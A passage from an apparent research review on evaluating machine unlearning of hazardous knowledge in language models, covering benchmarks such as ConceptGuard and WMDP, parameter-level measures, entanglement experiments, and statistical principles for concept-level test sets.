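On Llama, RMU raised separation from −0.06 to 0.31, half the retain-only reference's value. That closed a little over half of the gap to the reference, so Kale and Harris's conclusion that current methods fail to enhance separation seems too harsh. Gradient ascent on Qwen is a clearer failure. Its harmfulness of 0.07 was the lowest for Qwen in the table, so a test of harmful questions alone would have ranked it first. But its helpfulness had fallen to 0.08, so the model was no longer useful.

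RMU's separation rose with model size, from 0.26 on the 3B version of Qwen to 0.37 on the 7B and 0.53 on the 32B, while SimNPO's stayed at 0.41 on the two larger models. Those models have no retain-only references, so we don't know how much of the gap remained.

Scores vary widely between concepts, which the average doesn't show. On the small Qwen model, robotics and surveillance were among the three worst-separated concepts with all four methods. Automation was among the worst on Llama with every method, but among the best on Qwen with three of them. A developer can't assume that a concept that separates well in one model will do so in another. Shrinking the forget set raised the overall score only slightly, which Kale and Harris attribute to the larger share of retain data.

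Several features of the benchmark limit what we can conclude from it about hazardous knowledge. The models learned the harmful behaviour just before unlearning, so removing it may be easier than removing knowledge from pretraining. The retain-only reference is also an easier standard than it would be for pretraining knowledge, because a model that learns enough ordinary science might still work out some of the hazardous part. Different models wrote the harmful and benign answers, so an unlearning method could separate them partly by style. The scores partly measure memorisation because the test questions come from the training answers. Kale and Harris also used the same untuned settings throughout, and tuning them might have improved separation.

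### Changes inside the model

A model's answers may not reveal everything that unlearning has altered. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look at the parameters instead. For a given collection of text, they compute how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter:

sensitivity of parameter i = average over the texts of (∂ loss / ∂ parameter i)²

They then compare the sensitivities before and after unlearning. The *shift* is the size of the difference divided by the size of the original sensitivities. They calculate it for the forget material, for *adjacent* material, which is from the same field but should stay, and for *generic* text from Wikipedia. The *adjacency gap* is the shift on forget material minus the shift on adjacent material, so a selective method should have a large positive gap.

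For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP, the shift was 7.05% on forget material, 6.04% on adjacent material and 0.24% on generic text. Comparing forget material only with generic text would make RMU look almost perfectly targeted. The gap of about one point between forget and adjacent material is uncertain, since the margin of error on the adjacent figure is 1.19 points.

Ataee and Triantafillou sort results into four classes: almost no change, change concentrated on the forget material, change at least as large on adjacent material, and change that also reaches generic text. Of the 12 methods they tried in this setting, only RMU concentrated its change on the forget material. But RMU's class varied by model. It changed adjacent material at least as much as forget material in Zephyr, and it changed almost nothing in Qwen3-32B.

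These shifts are poor evidence of lost knowledge. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a substitute answer, shifted adjacent material by 17.82% and forget material by 7.60%, but accuracy on adjacent MMLU questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. RMU caused a much smaller shift, yet accuracy on those questions fell by 27.9%. Across the 12 methods, the adjacency gap had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in accuracy (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou recommend treating the measure as a reason for further testing, not as proof that knowledge was damaged or removed.

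### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Earlier experiments on entanglement, the overlap between forget and retain material inside a model, varied the data or the unlearning method, which left other explanations open. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles, but varied the share of training steps, from 0% to 100%, that directed what the model learned from biology articles into a small set of parameters. Models with a higher share of these steps had less overlap between biology and other subjects, by three different measures.

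Every model then unlearned biology with each of three methods, and the damage was compared at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on retained subjects as the least entangled models. With a method that pushes the parameters away from their starting values, it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The models lost more on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which no method used for training, than on distant subjects.

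Wybitul and colleagues note that their training method may have changed more than entanglement. It concentrated biology in a few parameters, and knowledge stored in one place might be easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with those of other subjects. The experiment also treats all of biology as the target, so it doesn't test whether a model can lose one use of a biological concept and keep another. But it is good evidence that how much unlearning harms a model's knowledge of other subjects depends partly on how the model learned, and not only on the unlearning method.

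Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tried to estimate the damage unlearning would do before running it. They made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity was 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same topic and 2.42 times on other topics. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Two other unlearning methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did much less damage, but it was again greatest on the forget set and smallest on other topics.

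The best single predictor of the damage was the distance between the forget set and the test material, measured with a standard tool for comparing the meaning of texts. A retain test on distant subjects is therefore likely to show little damage, even if the model has lost knowledge closer to the forget set. It is less clear how precisely Su and colleagues can rank the risks in advance. For UNDIAL on Llama, they report a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.59 in one analysis and at least 0.86 in another. They did not test RMU.

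### Is the loss an acceptable price?

A developer might reasonably accept losing some harmless knowledge in order to remove dangerous knowledge. A student who gets no help with virology can open a textbook, whereas helping one person build a weapon could kill many people. Some of the loss may also be unavoidable, because hazardous subjects presumably depend on ordinary science, just as the reasons for baking bread with steam depend partly on general facts about moisture. If a safe question requires knowledge that the developer means to remove, the model should be unable to answer it.

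Attempts to repair the damage also suggest that the trade-off is real. When Ko and colleagues tried to restore the lost knowledge directly, harmful answers came back. Adding the questions they had found to the retain set and unlearning again kept harmful answers at zero, but the share of nearby questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds, and the search kept finding new gaps in the model's knowledge.

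A developer can judge how much harmless knowledge unlearning removes only by measuring the loss in the subjects where it occurs. A one-point drop on MMLU is much less serious than losing half of a model's correct answers to safe biology questions. The people most affected may be those who protect others, such as doctors and network defenders, because their work is closest to the hazardous knowledge being removed.

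A method that suppresses a field's vocabulary may make the model fail on harmless questions while leaving the hazardous knowledge in place. In ConceptGuard, two base models had a retain-only reference. In both cases, the reference had lower harmfulness and higher helpfulness than the same base model unlearned with RMU or SimNPO, so at least some of the loss of helpfulness in that setting was unnecessary.

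The reply is strongest for catastrophic hazards, but nobody has measured how much of the loss is avoidable in those cases. ConceptGuard excludes catastrophic hazards, and the boundary questions lack a reference model that learned the safe material without the hazardous material.

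## How can a test set match the structure of a hazardous domain?

Randomly sampled questions show roughly how much a model still knows about the pool they came from, but not which ideas the model has kept. To find that out, researchers have to decide which ideas make up the domain and test each one. Published work supports eight principles for building such a test. None of the benchmarks described so far follows all eight, and some of the principles are inferences from the evidence rather than established practice.

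| Principle | Closest precedent | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target before sampling | WMDP's expert accounts of the danger | Standard advice, unevenly followed |
| Confirm that the model knew the material | CONFS's repeated questioning | Established for people and single facts |
| Hold out whole concepts as well as single items | Deeb and Roger's held-out MMLU categories | Inference |
| Include supporting facts and indirect questions | Deep unlearning, SUITE | Tried on harmless facts; an inference for hazardous domains |
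| Pair harmful with benign uses | ConceptGuard | New in 2026 |
| Report each concept and the worst one beside the average | SUITE's worst-case scoring across wordings | Separate scores are standard advice; the worst-concept score is an inference |
| Keep a random sample as a baseline | Pal and colleagues' random subsets | Random sampling is established; its use as a control here is an inference |
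| Compare with a model that never learned the material | TOFU's and MUSE's retrained models | Established for deleting data, rare for hazardous knowledge |

### Deciding what the model should forget

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) lists accurately identifying the target knowledge as one of the unsolved problems on which unlearning depends. Benchmark makers often leave their targets vague. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. It recommends a precise definition that also lists what it excludes, and a separate measurement for each component.

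*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spider-Man to show how a target can be too narrow or too broad. If a company removes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man it can find, photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes may remain. If it removes everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, it loses far more than it meant to.

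A definition of the bread domain might list 20 concepts and sort the questions about each into those that test knowledge the model should lose, those that test knowledge it should keep, and borderline cases. Scoring the borderline cases separately would keep them from determining the result.

This takes a lot of expert time, and the boundaries may still be arbitrary. Bogen and colleagues describe dual-use topics as "broad and under-specified", and point out that ordinary school chemistry can support dangerous conclusions, but removing all of it would go too far. Lizzo and Heck also list the boundaries of forgetting as an open problem. Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever assembled the pool already drew a boundary, usually without writing it down.

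### Checking what the model knew beforehand

A wrong answer after unlearning is evidence of forgetting only if the model could answer the question before. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, therefore uses celebrities about whom the original model answered questions well. CONFS goes further by asking each question several times.

For a hazardous domain, the equivalent is to score the original model on every concept before unlearning. Concepts on which it was already at chance provide no evidence about the unlearning method. The scoring adds little work, since it only requires running the original model on the test.

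But selecting questions this way can exaggerate forgetting. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets about 625 right, including 125 lucky guesses. If a researcher keeps only those 625 and asks them again with the options in a new order, the same model will get about 531 right, so its score falls from 100% to 85% without any unlearning. Repeating the questions before selecting them removes most of the lucky guesses, and reporting the score on the full set shows how much the selection mattered.

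A test can also underestimate what a model still knows. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, warns that this may happen when a test takes only the model's most likely answer, and recommends looking at many sampled answers.

### Holding out whole concepts

Researchers who leave single facts out of the forget set can test whether forgetting spreads within a concept. To test whether it spreads between concepts, they also have to leave out some concepts entirely. For example, a forget set on bread might include most facts about fermentation, keep a few back for the test, and contain nothing about crusts. Harmless questions that use the same vocabulary would complete the design. In idealised form, the results would separate four explanations for a low score:

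| Test questions | Only the listed facts are gone | Whole concepts are gone | The whole subject is gone | The model fails on the subject's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Other facts about the same concepts | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Concepts left out entirely | High | High | Low | Low |
| Harmless questions with the same terms | High | High | High | Low |

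Real results will lie between these patterns. For instance, a lower score on crusts could come from an overlap with fermentation that the researchers hadn't noticed.

Deeb and Roger held out whole MMLU categories for a different purpose. The idea that holding out categories could show how far forgetting spreads is an inference from the experiments on small forget sets.

Developers can leave part of a hazard out of the forget set in an experiment and still try to remove all of it from the model they release. With 20 concepts in five groups of four, they would run the unlearning method five times, leaving out a different group each time, and then use the complete set for the released model. Five short unlearning runs take far less compute than one retraining.

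The partly unlearned models could also help to check the test itself. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a harmless task in which a model learns every combination of a set of colours and a set of shapes. In one analysis, they considered requests to forget two combinations at once, such as the red circle and the blue square, and scaled the test's score so that deleting both gave 100%. They then used models retrained without various combinations to look for the best scoring rule of a certain simple kind.

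When every comparison model still had both requested combinations, the highest score among them was between 14% and 18%. When some of the models lacked one of the two, it rose to between 42% and 44%. All 120 possible requests met a 25% limit with the easier comparisons, but none did with the harder ones. A test may therefore look reliable only because nobody has tried it on a model that has lost just part of what was meant to be deleted.

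### Other routes and other uses

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that benchmark scores show forgetting only under the kinds of question the benchmark includes. The evidence for adding reverse and indirect questions to a test set comes mainly from SUITE, and the evidence for adding supporting facts comes from the work on deep unlearning. Barez and colleagues expect supporting facts to matter in hazardous domains too, because a model might rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it has kept.

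Testing supporting facts helps show whether those that remain after unlearning still reveal the target when combined, so they must be judged as a group. Including a fact in the test doesn't mean the model should forget it. For example, knowing that steam keeps surfaces moist should not count as a failure to forget bread.

Every extra kind of question makes the test longer. A test that covers 20 concepts with 20 facts each, and asks about each fact in three forms for both a harmful and a benign use, would need 2,400 questions. Asking more questions about each fact also gives a model more chances to answer correctly by luck. If a fact counts as forgotten only when the model fails three separate four-option questions, a model that answers at random will be scored as retaining about 58% of the facts (1 − 0.75³). Scoring this strict therefore needs open-ended answers or a correction for guessing.

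Pairing harmful and benign uses of the same concept is the most direct way to find out whether a model has lost one use or the whole concept. *BLUR* had already combined forget and retain questions in one message, but ConceptGuard pairs uses of the same concept. The scores have to preserve this pairing. In the colour and shape task, Luo and colleagues applied several scoring rules to the same outputs from retrained models. Rules that counted colours and shapes separately did not reliably detect any of the 256 possible deletions, while rules that counted combinations detected them all. By analogy, scoring concepts and uses separately could miss that a model has lost the benign use of one particular concept.

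The main objection to pairing harmful questions with benign ones is that the two questions in some pairs require exactly the same knowledge. Test writers have to mark these pairs in advance, or they will blame the unlearning method for failing at an impossible task.

### Tests that teach the answers

Researchers sometimes test whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge by giving it extra training or text and seeing whether the answers return. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the added training or text may itself have supplied the answers, which would make unlearning look worse than it was.

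After training on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, Phi-1.5 was significantly more accurate on other questions in the collection. This small language model was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors beforehand. It may have picked up patterns in how the questions were written, or just become better at multiple choice. In either case, a similar rise in an unlearned model's accuracy wouldn't prove that the model had kept the facts.

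Feng and colleagues support their argument about added text with a calculation. Choosing among four options takes two bits of information, so about 1,430 bits are enough to give the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions. A text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. This shows only that the text could hold the answers, and someone who chose it without seeing most of them could hardly have put them in. Their other evidence is more persuasive. They prepared a text with the help of a model that had memorised the test, and adding it raised another model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8%, with no unlearning involved.

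They derive two principles from these results. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little information as possible to the model. *Downstream task awareness* means a test should reflect the various ways people will use the model. The second principle matters because results can depend on the form of the answer. In one of their tests on WMDP's biology questions, accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it wrote the answer.

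Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add, and report results for several answer formats. They also suggest memorisation tests as a demanding extra check. If such a test shows that a model has memorised an example, unlearning has failed, but a negative result is inconclusive.

These are proposals, and their measures of added information are rough. The experiments cover only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, so they show that the flaws exist but not how common they are. Researchers can already control for the problem by running the same test on a model that never learned the material, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. If that model's score also rises, the test is supplying information that the model didn't have.

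### A model that never learned the material

A reference model also shows what ignorance looks like. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compared unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with models trained without TOFU's forgotten authors. For each question, they sampled answers from both models and calculated

distance = average of log(P_ref ÷ P_unl) over the reference model's answers + average of log(P_unl ÷ P_ref) over the unlearned model's answers

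where P_ref and P_unl are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to an answer. Training is partly random, so even two reference models differ. Cho and colleagues therefore trained three with different random seeds and used the distance between them as a noise floor. None of the five unlearning methods came near it.

When asked what an invented author's father did for a living, the reference models gave plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer. The unlearned models mostly produced a repeated word, gibberish or a refusal.

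The same experiments showed that a score can depend heavily on the reference answer. After gradient ascent on 1% of the authors, TOFU's p-value was about 10⁻⁵ with the usual paraphrased answers and about 10⁻³¹ with the original ones. The first figure already indicates that unlearning failed, but it understates the extent. In the published examples, the model still gave the original answers word for word.

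Requiring a distance near zero would be too strict for hazardous knowledge, because a developer may well prefer a model that declines to answer, even though it behaves differently from a reference model that guesses. The reference is more useful for interpreting the scores on each concept. If a model that never learned the material gets 45% on a concept because the wrong options are easy to rule out, 45% after unlearning doesn't indicate surviving knowledge.

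The main difficulty is the cost of retraining a reference model. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) calls it impractical to retrain a large model without hazardous material, and instead compares its WMDP results with those of the original model. Smaller reference models are feasible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with a domain filtered out, and compared them with models unlearned using RMU. Findings from models of this size may not hold for much larger ones.

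Filtering the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model is ignorant of a domain. *DETER* (2026) points out that a filter only estimates which documents teach a domain, so it is only a proxy for what the finished model will know. Bogen and colleagues give a harmless example. CommonCanvas, an image generator, had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse in its training data, but it can still draw something very like him because the data included people's own photographs showing the character. Researchers therefore need to test a reference model on each concept before treating it as ignorant.

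### An average can hide two intact concepts

Suppose a model is meant to forget 20 concepts in baking. After unlearning, it answers at the 25% chance level on 18 of them, but still gets 75% on the other two. With equal numbers of questions on each concept, the average is

(18 × 25% + 2 × 75%) ÷ 20 = 30%

On 100 random questions, the standard error of this average is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points. A score of 30% is only about one standard error above chance, so the test would miss the two surviving concepts because it can't distinguish this model from one that guesses on every question.

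A larger test could distinguish a score of 30% from the 25% expected from guessing, but it wouldn't show how the remaining knowledge is distributed. Detecting that difference four times out of five takes roughly 480 questions, and WMDP has more than that on biology. But a model could average 30% by remembering about 7% of every concept and guessing the rest, or by remembering much more about a few concepts. Models often score about 30% on WMDP's biology questions after RMU, and that average doesn't show which of these happened.

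Luo and colleagues found a large gap between average and target-by-target scores in the colour and shape task. They asked each method to delete every combination, one at a time. A combination counted as covered if the test detected its deletion in at least 90% of trials and wrongly reported it as deleted in at most 5% of trials for each other request. With 256 combinations, NPO with a retain term had an average detection rate of 100% but covered only 2.5% of the combinations, because deleting one often suppressed others too.

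Retraining covered every combination at all three sizes of the task. Among the approximate methods in the main comparison, the best result fell from 97.9% with 16 combinations to 29.2% with 64 and 16.5% with 256, and a different method led at each size. Part of this fall may come from the rule, since a method has to avoid false alarms on many more combinations in the larger task. Training time also mattered, as five of the 28 configurations that Luo and colleagues tried across different training lengths covered all 256 combinations, each after 800 updates.

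How much the worst concept matters depends on how the concepts work together. If someone needs all 20 to bake a loaf, removing any one of them from the model may be enough to prevent it, and the two that remain after unlearning are harmless by themselves. Those two matter much more if each concept is useful alone, or if the person can look up the other 18. Bogen and colleagues raise this last possibility when they ask what happens if a model supplies the one piece that a user lacks. Developers seldom know what users already know, so they have good reason to report the score for the worst concept, but that score doesn't measure danger.

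### The case for random sampling

The average score on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole pool, and its standard error is easy to calculate. The sample is also easy to draw, and other researchers can repeat the procedure. Random sampling doesn't require a disputed list of concepts, and it prevents the tester from favouring questions that a method handles well.

Many benchmarks would be better with more random sampling. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any, while 12.3% relied entirely on conveniently available data and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. They recommend random sampling or *stratified* sampling, in which researchers divide the pool into groups and sample from each.

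However, the quality of the estimate depends on the pool. Bean and colleagues describe a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A random sample of its questions would give an unbiased estimate of performance on that exam, but wouldn't show how well someone handles larger numbers. Similarly, a pool of baking questions might have 300 on starters and ten on crusts because questions on starters are easier to write. A random sample would then give starters 30 times as much weight as crusts, regardless of their importance.

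The average may also be the wrong measure for safety. It measures how often a typical query will get a useful answer, but a developer may care more about whether any important part of the capability remains, which the average can't show.

These objections don't require a choice between the two designs, because weighting a stratified test's concept scores by each concept's share of the pool gives the same average. In the baking example, five questions on each of the 20 concepts would give that average a standard error of 4.3 points instead of 4.6. Stratifying adds little precision to the average, but it ensures that every concept gets some questions.

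A random sample is still useful as a control. If a random forget set and a concept-level one gave the same results on both kinds of question, the labor-intensive list of concepts would have added nothing in that domain.

### How many questions does each concept need?

Scoring each concept separately takes far more questions than scoring the average. With four questions per concept, as in Diamant and colleagues' boundary questions, the standard error of a concept's score can reach √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4), or 25 percentage points. A model that guesses on every question has about a 5% chance of getting at least three of the four right on a given concept, and about a 65% chance of doing so on at least one of 20 concepts. The concept that appears least unlearned will therefore often be one where the model guessed luckily.

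With 20 questions per concept and a threshold of 11 correct answers, the chance of a false alarm on any of the concepts falls to about 8%. The test would still catch a concept on which the model scores 75% almost every time. It would need 400 questions in all, fewer than WMDP has on biology, although detecting smaller remnants of knowledge would require more. The questions also have to cover different facts, because ten wordings of one question aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

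### Who draws the concepts, and who sees them?

Experts will divide a domain differently, and the division affects the result. If a model scores 75% on one intact concept and 25% on each of four forgotten ones, an expert who tests the intact concept separately will see the 75%. An expert who merges all five will see an average of 35%, which looks much less alarming.

Experts can disagree considerably even when they share a set of categories. In Bean and colleagues' review, two experts independently coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were classifying benchmarks, not hazardous concepts, so the figure is only an analogy. To check a test set, two groups of experts could divide the same questions separately. If the same questions reveal surviving knowledge under both divisions, the finding doesn't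 depend on one group's view of the domain.

Secrecy is harder to resolve. A detailed public list of the ideas behind a dangerous capability, with notes on how they support one another, could help someone acquire that capability. Bogen and colleagues note that in extreme cases a single item of data may be a safety risk. Publishing results could also be risky, because people could use a table of the concepts a released model retains to decide what to ask it.

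WMDP avoids part of this problem by testing related knowledge instead. Developers of a concept-level test could publish its sampling method, the number of questions per concept and the distribution of scores, including the worst, while keeping the concepts' names and the questions private. Private questions are also less likely to end up in training data, which is one reason Bean and colleagues recommend holding some back for any benchmark. But if the concepts are private, outsiders can't check whether they are sensible or whether an important one is missing. Independent evaluators with confidential access could check this, though the public would have to trust their judgement.
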